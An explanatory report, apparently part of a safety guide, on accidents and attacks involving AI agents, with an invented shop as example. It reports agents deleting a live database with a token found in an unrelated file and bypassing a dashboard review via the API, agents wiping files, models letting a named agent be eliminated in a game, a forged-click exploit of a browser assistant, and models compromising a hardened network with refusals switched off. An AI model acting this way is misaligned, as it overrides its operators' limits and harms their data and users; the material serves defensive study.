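Any of several ordinary measures would have prevented the loss or made it trivial:

| Link in the chain | Who reports it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A login mismatch in staging leads the agent to delete storage | Crane; Railway agrees that nobody asked for a deletion | Separate environments |
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Both, though only Crane says the file was unrelated | No live credentials within the agent's reach |
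| The token allows more than its owner knew | Both | Narrow credentials |
| One request deletes the volume at once | Both | Trial run, delayed deletion, undo |
| The backups disappear with the data | Crane; Railway had a further copy elsewhere | Independent backups |

Separate environments give the test copy and the live system different accounts and credentials, so a mistake in one can't reach the other. PocketOS had a staging environment, but one token gave access to both it and the live system. The mistake is not unusual. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. The invented shop can check its own separation by trying to open the live order database from the test environment, which should fail.

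A token with narrower permissions could not have deleted anything. PocketOS had misjudged what its token could do, so an owner should test what a credential allows instead of assuming it is limited to its intended purpose. For example, the shop could use its parcel-tracking token to request a list of databases. The request is harmless, and it should fail if the token is properly restricted.

A trial run shows what a command would change without changing anything. A trial run of the PocketOS deletion could have shown that the volume belonged to the live system. The agent might have ignored that, so a separate program should check the result and block any deletion that would affect live data. The real command should also include the number of its trial run and fail if anything has changed since. Railway's dashboard already let people review a batch of changes before applying them, but the agent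 bypassed it by sending its request to the API.

Crane wants every destructive command to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name protects against a careless person, but an agent can type it just as easily, so only approval through a channel the agent can't use would have helped here.

Delayed deletion hides data at first and erases it later. Abdelwahab's rule of thumb is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but gave no grace period for those deleted through its API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, an employee explains this difference to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to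 its API.

The delay has to last longer than the owner is away. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. If the invented shop's staff leave on Friday evening and return on Monday morning, they need a delay of at least three days, and five would cover most holiday weekends. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten the delay. The delay requires some extra storage and keeps data that a customer wants erased on the disk a few days longer.

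An independent backup is kept in a different account and can't be deleted with any credential that can delete the original. Changes made after the latest backup are lost if the original is deleted, so with nightly backups the shop would lose at most a day's changes to its order database.

Restoring a backup can itself cause an accident. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. If the shop restored last night's backup of its order database, today's refunds would appear unpaid, and the assistant might pay them again. Before restarting the assistant, the shop has to copy today's refunds from the payment system into the restored database.

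Several safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail independently, as the shop's photo check and the carrier's records do. At PocketOS, three apparent safeguards failed together because one account-wide token gave access from staging to the live system and allowed a deletion that also erased the attached backups.

Agents also work too fast for a person to interrupt. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. At that rate, almost 480 files a second, a rule that halted the agent after 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second. Such a limit would not have saved PocketOS, which lost everything to a single request. It also helps little when the files are few but valuable, as with the finished television season that an agent wiped from a production server, according to Tom's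 Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. For such actions the owner needs the delay and the backup.

### Prices and markets that ran away

PocketOS's agent made a recognisable mistake, but automated systems that react to each other can produce absurd results even when each does exactly what its owner intended.

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on Amazon for more than 1.7 million dollars each. Eisen tracked the prices and explained the cause in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the rival's program set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen's best guess was that the rival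 didn't own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered.

Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Engineers call this number the gain of a feedback loop. If it exceeds 1, the price grows without limit. Had the rival's price started at 50 dollars, the number of rounds n needed to reach the peak would follow from

50 × 1.268ⁿ = 23,698,655.93, so n = ln(473,973) ÷ ln(1.268) ≈ 55

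At one round a day, that is about eight weeks. Then somebody apparently noticed, and the first seller's price fell to 106.23 dollars.

Neither multiplier looks dangerous alone, but together they raise the price every round. A seller who tested either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. If both sellers had undercut each other by the factor 0.9983, the gain would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds, which would also have ruined a business, but more slowly. Eisen points out that the programs had no sanity check on their prices. With a ceiling of 500 dollars, either program would have stopped after about ten rounds, and its owner could have investigated more than six weeks earlier.

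The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs and took minutes. Major American share indices lost more than 5 percent of their value, according to the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts and used a program to do it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official investigation, the program sold 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

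The rule makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the investigators' finding that within 14 seconds high-speed trading programs traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. At 9% of volume, the rule would have called for selling another 2,430 contracts in response to that burst alone, although those programs had absorbed only about 200 between them.

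CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It replied that the order was an ordinary hedge making up 1.3 percent of the day's volume in the contract, and that the exchange's controls had worked as designed. Both sides can be right about the facts, since the investigators' lesson (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010) also concerns how automated selling interacts with other trading programs, and includes a warning that high volume does not reliably indicate a market's ability to absorb an order. A small input can set off a large feedback loop, so the size of an order is a poor measure of the danger.

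Exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt an automated process when a measured quantity passes a limit. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A later version, which the CFTC describes, compares the price with a band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the price leaves the band and does not return within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Another rule halted trading across the whole market if the S&P 500 fell 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close.

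As of 2013, CME used the same three percentages for its share index futures, and a halt in the stock market also halted trading in the S&P 500 futures. Without that link, sellers locked out of one market could have moved to the other. Similarly, if the invented shop halts refunds by email but the supplier's agent can still request them by another route, the loop can continue there.

### The supplier's agent and the night of automatic replies

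Messages between two agents can multiply as the textbook's price did. Suppose each message between the invented refund assistant and the supplier's agent causes r further messages on average. One message leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, each original message leads to 5 messages in total, counting itself. With r = 0.95 it leads to 20, and with r = 0.99 it leads to 100. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the agents keep sending messages until something outside the loop stops them.

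The formula explains why a system can look healthy in tests and fail soon afterwards. Raising r from 0.80 to 0.85 adds fewer than two messages to the total, but the same increase from 0.95 brings r to 1, where the loop runs away. A team that counts only messages per day may see little change until r is close to that point. It should estimate r by recording which message caused which, then dividing the number of caused messages by the number of messages that could have caused them.

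The two agents usually behave differently, so whether an exchange dies out depends on the product of their reply rates. If each answers 90 percent of the messages it receives, a full round multiplies the number of messages by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and every exchange dies out. If the supplier's programmers then add an automatic receipt to each reply, their agent sends 1.8 messages for each one it receives, and a full round multiplies the number by 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62. After ten rounds, one message has become about 124. The change looks harmless to the supplier's team, which can't see the problem without knowing how the shop's assistant treats receipts.

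The easiest fix is to stop replying to messages that need no reply. Each agent's software can label receipts and status notices as automatic, and the other side's software can file them without showing them to the model. Otherwise, a language model may answer an automatic thank-you message with another thank-you. Labels work only if both companies use them correctly, so the shop also needs limits it can enforce alone.

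### Message limits, request numbers, timeouts and breakers

A message limit caps the loop whatever the value of r. The shop's software could allow six automatic messages per order per day, then pass the order to staff. If 100 orders looped at once, the assistant could still send 600 messages in a day, so the shop also needs a limit on total messages to the supplier. Exchanges use message limits too. One large exchange in the CFTC's survey of existing controls capped the number of messages per second from each connected user and charged fees to firms that sent many orders but completed few trades.

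Even with a limit on messages, two messages can request the same refund, so each refund needs a unique number. The software around the assistant builds this number from the order, the item and the type of action, so it is always the same for the same refund. The payment system stores the number with the result. If another request arrives with the same number and amount, the payment system returns the stored result without paying again. If the amount is different, it refuses the request.

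Two mistakes can stop request numbers from preventing duplicate refunds. If the model makes up the number, a second attempt may get a different one and be treated as a new refund. If the payment system deletes the numbers after a day, a request retried after a weekend will go through twice. The shop should keep the numbers for at least as long as an order can qualify for a refund.

A timeout limits how long one program waits for another. It prevents a stuck system from blocking everything that depends on it, but it doesn't reveal what happened to the request. The payment system may never have received the request, may have rejected it, or may have made the payment but its confirmation was lost. This uncertainty led to the double payment in the shop's earlier hazard analysis, where the model treated a slow confirmation as a failure. After a timeout, the software should use the request number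 to check the request's status, and resend the request only if the payment system has no record of it.

Repeated attempts can also overload a system that is merely slow. Suppose the assistant's model tries a failed tool call three times, the software around it tries each of those calls three times, and the payment company's program tries each request it receives three times. One refund then produces up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, when the payment system is least able to handle them. Only one layer should retry. It should wait longer after each failure, such as one, two, four and then eight seconds, plus a small random delay so that many waiting programs don't all retry at once. Language models make this problem worse because a model that reads an error message may try again even if nobody programmed it to.

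The circuit breaker guards against loops that nobody foresaw. Setting one means choosing a quantity to measure, a limit and a period. The choice of quantity mattered in the flash crash, because the selling program relied on trading volume when it should also have tracked the price. For the shop, refunds paid and goods ordered measure the harm more directly than the number of emails does. The hourly limit on refunds already restricts how much money the shop can lose, so a breaker on messages mainly gives earlier warning.

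Suppose the shop and the supplier exchange about 40 automatic messages on a normal day and never more than 10 in an hour. A breaker set at 30 messages in any 60 minutes leaves room for a busy day. If a loop produces a message every 30 seconds, the breaker trips after 15 minutes. A slower loop, with one message every three minutes, produces only 20 an hour, so it would stay under the limit and continue all night. A second limit of 100 messages a day would stop it after five hours. Catching both fast and slow loops takes limits over different periods, as it did for fast and slow thefts in the refund limit calculation.

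In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital launched new software that conflicted with code already in place. The firm's system built up much larger positions than intended, and the CFTC puts the loss at 440 million dollars. By some reports, about 40 minutes passed before anyone intervened, which would average 11 million dollars a minute. Price swings triggered trading pauses in five shares, but Knight's orders had affected almost 150, so circuit breakers based on each share's price did not prevent most of the damage. A limit on the firm's total position would have been a more direct protection.

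That is a reason to set limits in more than one place. The CFTC describes similar controls at the trading firm, at the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, and at the exchange. Each can choose its own limits, and if the exchange enforces its own, a trader can't avoid them by moving to a clearing firm with lax ones. In the invented shop, the monitor in front of the assistant and the payment system behind it can both cap refunds. The payment system's cap would still work if a programmer accidentally disconnected the monitor.

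A breaker can halt the assistant halfway through a task, after it has cancelled an order but before it has paid the refund. The shop can reduce this risk by having software record both steps as one job and finish the second before halting, as long as the job is within the refund limit. If a breaker trips too often, staff learn to reset it without checking why it tripped.

### Several agents sharing one task

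The invented shop can't impose the same safeguards on every agent it deals with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The shop has all three cases, because it runs its own photo check and assistant, has a contract with the supplier, and deals with customers who may use agents to write emails.

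Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation has less control over interactions with a supplier than over those within its own system, and least over interactions with customers' agents. The shop can forbid automatic thanks within its own system, and it can require labels and request numbers in its contract with the supplier. It can't expect anything of customers' agents, so it has to rely on limits it enforces on its own side. Those limits work in all three cases, which is a reason to design them first.

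Inside one organisation, the most common accident is probably miscoordination, where two agents, or an agent and a person, change the same thing. The Anthropic agents that interfered with each other on a shared computer each had a sensible task, but no software had reserved files for any of them. A reservation system solves the simple cases. For example, an agent claims an order before working on it, and the claim expires after about five minutes in case the agent crashes.

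The database can detect the remaining collisions by checking version numbers. Suppose the assistant reads an order at 10:00, when the record is at version 7. A staff member refunds it by hand at 10:01, raising the version to 8. At 10:02 the assistant requests a refund and cites version 7. The database rejects the request, and the assistant has to read the order again. This check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and it works equally well for staff.

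Errors also spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues note that early errors in long plans compound over every later step, partly because there is no correct answer to check a plan against. If each of five agents in a chain handles its part correctly 98 percent of the time and nobody checks their work, the whole chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). With ten agents, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time.

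A checking agent helps less if it sees only the previous agent's summary, because a wrong order number in a summary looks just like a right one. In the invented shop, agents should pass on the order number and let the next program look up the price and date in the database, so that it doesn't rely on a price or date that an agent misread. Where a number has to come from a model, ordinary software can at least check that it is possible, for instance that the refund is no larger than the price.

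Shared weaknesses are harder to remove. Two agents that run on the same model may both misread the same email, and both of Railway's April customers ran into the same deletion interface. Mixing models from different companies should reduce these shared failures, but an experiment in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) suggests it won't eliminate them.

Chen had language models play a game for three agents. Each agent holds some units of a resource and decides how many to put into a common fund. All three survive if the fund reaches a threshold; otherwise, a rule determines which agent is eliminated. Elimination stands for something like slowing an agent down or shutting it off. In one set-up, the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. The two richer agents have enough to reach the threshold by themselves, but if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round,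 they can also keep their units and let the poorest be eliminated.

Seven models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played 33,924 games in 228 set-ups. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. When the rule targeted the poorest agent, the models eliminated that agent in 30 to 87 percent of games.

Chen then kept the rule the same but removed the sentence in the instructions that named the agent that would bear the loss. This part used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 17 set-ups, with one round per game. When the instructions named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated, the models eliminated it in 81 percent of games. Without that sentence, they did so in 22 percent, and average contributions to the fund rose from 29 to 129 percent of the threshold.

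Chen concludes that naming the victim drives the effect, but the deleted sentence also told agents who would suffer. Without it, a richer agent couldn't be sure that someone else would suffer for a shortfall, so it had a good reason to contribute. The result therefore seems to depend more on knowing who will suffer than on wording. Chen's other tests fit this reading. Removing the dramatic language from a three-round game lowered the rate only from 87 to 84 percent. Leaving out the name in three-round games lowered it only to 65 percent, because the agents inferred the rule from the first elimination.

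The standard instructions also told the agents to survive and become the richest, which encourages ruthless play. When given a cooperative goal instead, the models still eliminated the named agent in 68 percent of three-round games. The game is very simple, the agents do not communicate, and the models are no longer the newest. The results are better evidence that such rules can matter a great deal than of how a particular team of agents will behave.

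Real deployments contain rules like this, often in a single line of configuration. The invented shop might run three agents that share a computing budget, and tell them that the one with the smallest queue will be switched off if they overspend. The two busier agents would then have less reason to save. Spreading the cut across all three looks fairer but may not be safer, because Chen found no rule that was safest for every model. Six of the seven models did best when no agent was eliminated until the end of the game. The seventh, Gemini 3 Pro, did best when the rule targeted the richest agent, which was the worst rule for four of the others. The shop would have to test its rule on its own agents, and retest it whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the budget.

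## Protecting servers, credentials and model weights from intruders

Every safeguard in the invented shop, from the refund limit to the circuit breaker, is a program on a computer. An intruder who takes over that computer can switch the program off, and an intruder who steals the payment token can request refunds without going through the assistant.

### What an intruder wants

| Target | What the intruder gains | Main protection |
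|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, free of its owner's restrictions | Few copies, tight access, limits on outgoing data |
| Control of outputs | Replies and actions that serve the intruder | Signed files, few people who can change them |
| Data | Customers' messages and order records | Encryption, separation between customers, early deletion |
| Computing power | Free use of expensive chips or a hosted model | A login on every service, spending caps |
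| Credentials | Whatever the credentials open | Narrow permissions, short life, a guarded store |

A company that trained its own large model will worry most about the weights. For the invented shop, the payment token and order records matter more, because it fine-tuned a model that anyone can download. Its weights are worth little to a thief, although they may contain memorised parts of customers' old tickets.

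Computing power is an easily overlooked target for theft. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run hosted language models at the victim's expense, which it estimated could cost more than 46,000 dollars a day. If the shop normally pays 20 dollars a day for its language model, a daily cap of 60 dollars allows for busy days and leaves thieves little to gain.

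### Separate networks and patched serving software

Network separation divides computers into groups and blocks every connection between the groups that the work does not need. In the example shop, the mail server may pass emails to the assistant, only the monitor may reach the payment system, and nobody on the internet may reach the model server directly. An intruder who breaks into the mail server still has to get through another barrier to reach the payment system. According to CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), research machines need the same separation as live ones because they often hold the same weights and data.

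Most servers also contain a second, smaller computer called a management controller, which lets an administrator restart or reinstall the machine remotely. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software for these controllers, that let someone bypass the login and gain higher privileges. An intruder in the controller operates beneath the server's operating system and can get around its protections. Owners should install corrected firmware and put the controllers on a network that only administrators can reach. Restricting the network also helps against the next such flaw.

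Model-serving software loads the weights, receives requests and returns answers. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton, a widely used program of this kind, that could let an attacker without a login take over the server. The attacker could then copy the models, read the data passing through and change the answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07. Before the fix, a Triton server that accepted connections only from its owner's application was at much lower risk.

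### Customers who share a machine

Cloud providers often run several customers' software on one machine. The cheapest way to keep customers apart is to put each one's software in a container, a sealed-off area within a single operating system. In September 2024 NVIDIA repaired a flaw that could let software in a malicious container break out and take over the whole machine. The flaw was in the toolkit that connects containers to NVIDIA's chips, so it affected AI services in particular. The repair was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025.

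A virtual machine has its own operating system and isolates software more strongly than a container does. Renting a whole machine costs more, but no other customers share the hardware. The invented shop could reasonably run its photo check in a shared container and keep the monitor, which holds the payment credential, on its own machine.

Chips can also leak data. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The chips did not clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD chip running a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 181 megabytes leaked per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The chip's software can fix this by wiping the memory between programs. A customer can't see whether a provider has made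 this fix, which is a good reason to ask in writing before sending it other people's data.

### Credentials that expire

Software that works unattended needs credentials, and developers often leave them in ordinary files, where PocketOS's agent found its token. A credential store keeps credentials in one guarded place and issues each program a token that expires after, say, an hour. The thief who stole Drift's tokens could use them for at least ten days. If someone stole an hour-long payment token from the invented shop, the limit of eight refunds in any 60 minutes would cap the loss from that token at 800 dollars.

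Making tokens expire does little if the thief also steals the longer-lived credential that renews them, or stays on the server where new tokens arrive. The payment system can make a copied token useless on any other machine by tying it to a private key that never leaves the shop's server. If the intruder is still on that server, the only solution is to find and remove them.

Attackers also target the systems that store credentials. In May 2024 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored there for their applications. It revoked tokens, moved the secrets to a dedicated key management service and abolished tokens shared by whole organisations. Shared tokens make an investigation harder because the logs don't show which person used them.

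A mistake in the rules about identity can be as serious as a stolen token. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using them to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed one in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The result shows that these models can help defenders, and the shop could run a similar search on its own test environment.

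Credentials deserve this much attention because attackers often use them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gained access to real-world systems while undergoing security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

### A browser assistant that accepted forged clicks

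A system with valid credentials can still follow instructions from the wrong person. Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic assistant, works in the user's browser with the accounts the user has logged in to. A click on the claude.ai website can start one of nine built-in tasks, such as going through the user's Gmail. According to Constantin, the company Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that the assistant never checked whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge it.

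The rogue extension needed permission to run scripts on claude.ai. With that permission, it could start tasks aimed at the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the default mode the user still had to approve the task, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" did not see the approval request.

Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier report of a related flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this limited the requests callers could make without restricting who could make them. Manifold also reported a second flaw in the extension. According to TechRadar, Anthropic classified it as informational, arguing that only its own internal systems construct the parameter involved. Manifold reproduced both flaws with three Claude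 models, so a model that resists manipulation better would not have helped. The forged-click flaw was still present in the release current in July, eight versions after the original report.

Browsers already label each click as coming from a person or a script, so the assistant could start by checking that label. A stronger fix would be to move the button into the assistant's own panel, where other extensions can't run scripts.

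The invented shop has the same weakness if its staff approve refunds on a web page. An extension in a manager's browser could press "approve", and the monitor would receive a request from the manager's logged-in session. For unusual refunds, the shop can have the manager confirm on a phone that shows the order and the amount. It should also have the monitor accept only requests signed with the planning software's own key, because being on the same network doesn't prove who sent a command.

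### Keeping weights from leaving

Encryption protects weights copied from a disk or a backup. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the server can read them from memory. The owner therefore also has to limit the number of copies and the people and programs that can access them.

People with authorised access can also leak weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving researchers its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but takedowns cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that wants to keep control of the weights can host the model on its own servers and let partners send requests to it, instead of giving them the file.

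Weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Limiting how much data can leave a server slows the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second would take about 27 minutes. If software outside the server limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 200 days. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 50 days, with the server sending data at its limit around the clock. Anthropic announced early controls of this kind in May 2025.

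The limit on outgoing traffic has to apply to each server. A service that sends a billion replies a day, at 2 kilobytes each, sends 2 terabytes of legitimate traffic a day, enough to hold the whole model. Spread over 10,000 servers, that is 200 megabytes each. If every server has a full copy of the weights and a limit of twice its normal traffic, a thief working from one server would need 5,000 days to copy out the weights.

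Data can also leave through the model's ordinary answers. CISA and the NCSC warn that attackers may reconstruct a model by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by a team led by Nicholas Carlini, describes recovering the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars. The method relied on detailed probabilities that the service returned with its answers, and OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the team warned them. One layer is a small part of a model, but the case shows why a service should return no more detail than its customers need. The invented shop's customers receive only a reply, so they don't need the probabilities.

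Size limits don't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind models, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal this know-how and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for it.

### Hardware-protected computation

Some chips can keep weights encrypted even while a server uses them. This is known as confidential computing, and it works roughly as follows:

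1. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. It computes a hash of the software in that area and signs it, so that others can check what is running there.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version.
4. If both are right, it releases the key to the weights, and the protected software decrypts them.

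An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same powers, should then be unable to read the weights. The invented shop could therefore run its assistant on a cloud provider's machine without having to trust the provider's staff.

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD processors. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they could watch the traffic between processor and memory and recover signing keys. Such a key lets an attacker make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 3. The researchers also undermined the corresponding check for NVIDIA's AI chips. The attack works partly because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same coded text, which lets an observer recognise repeated values.

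Intel and AMD do not promise that the feature will stop physical attacks of this kind, so there is no simple update to install. The practical fix is to lock the building, control who handles the machines and accept signatures only from machines known to be inside. Confidential computing remains useful against intruders who come in over the network, but it is much less useful against a data centre's owner, even though not having to trust the owner is one of the main reasons to use it.

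### RAND's five security levels

The standard scale for protecting weights comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers at that level:

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
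|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to 1,000 dollars |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to 10,000 dollars |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to 1 million dollars |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to 10 million dollars |
| 5 | The same agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to 1 billion dollars |

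In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take years and probably government help. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out detailed requirements for that level, but it says only that such a system could "plausibly" stop such operations.

No developer publicly states its current level on the RAND scale, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, has to estimate it. Anthropic came fairly close to stating one in May 2025, when it said its new protections covered criminal groups and most other attackers but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That resembles level 3 without full protection against insiders. In its safety framework from the same year, Google DeepMind named RAND levels as targets, not as claims about its current security. They ranged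 from level 2 for several dangerous abilities to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI wrote before the release of its Astra models that it had scaled up tests of its security controls, but it didn't give a level.

Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging a company's security. A company can't publish every detail of its defences, but it could have an independent tester confirm that it meets a given level, and none of these statements includes such a confirmation. RAND's scale is also based on the assumption that skill costs money, because an attacker has to hire experts, but that assumption has quickly become dated.

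### A hardened network compromised for 168 dollars

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests of this kind, but not in this network, called Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the institute built the network over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

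| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. The institute had not previously seen models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in its simulated networks. Progress has been very fast. In April, the institute reported, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older and much weaker test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

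The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they began more or less as an intruder with a foothold would.

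The effect of other test conditions is harder to judge. The network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. The institute calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere above about 78 percent. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely its own network is to be compromised. They are still good evidence that an expert design review doesn't make a network safe from these models once an intruder is inside. Barriers inside the network, such as the one around the shop's monitor, and people who respond to alarms therefore matter more than they did before. The test included no one to respond to alarms, so it doesn't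 show how much such people would help.

The price matters as much as the success rate. An attack on the invented shop pays if

chance of success × gain > cost

Six hours of false refunds bring in at most $4,800. An attacker who pays an expert $5,000 for the work therefore loses money even if the attack succeeds. At $168, the attack is profitable on average once its chance of success exceeds 3.5 percent. On RAND's scale, $168 and less than a day of work are well within an amateur's means. Many small companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers had no time for them, and they can't count on that much longer.

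Criminals can't simply use GPT-6.2 Astra for this, because the public version has its safeguards on and OpenAI vets users who want fewer restrictions. Open-weight models can be downloaded without vetting. They trail closed models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, criminals could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

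### Patching in hours and exposing less

In response to the test, the NCSC urged companies to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. A rough measure of a company's exposure to new flaws is the number of programs outsiders can reach multiplied by the hours it takes to patch each one. If the invented shop has ten such programs and takes five days to patch them, the product is 1,200, while two programs patched in 12 hours give 24, one fiftieth as much. The shop can reduce the number of reachable programs by putting staff pages, the model server and the databases behind a login gateway, so that outsiders can reach only the website and the mail server.

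Patching quickly is hard because there are so many fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. A small team can't read that many notices, so it has to install fixes automatically, try them briefly in its test environment and keep the previous version ready in case something breaks.

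Installing fixes quickly also conflicts with the week's delay that protects the shop from tampered downloads. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes within hours on the two programs that outsiders can reach, after checking the supplier's signature, and to keep the delay for everything else. For those two programs, a known flaw is now probably more dangerous than a tampered update.

Real attackers have so far been less inventive than the models in the test. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the attacks exploited new weaknesses. Patching on time and keeping access tokens out of ordinary files would have prevented a good share of these attacks.

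### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

AI models can also help remove flaws before attackers exploit them. Many of the worst flaws come from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker can use such an error to take over the program with a specially made file. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for these errors in open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many errors but can't try every input. At a million inputs a second, trying every possible eight-byte input would take about 585,000 years.

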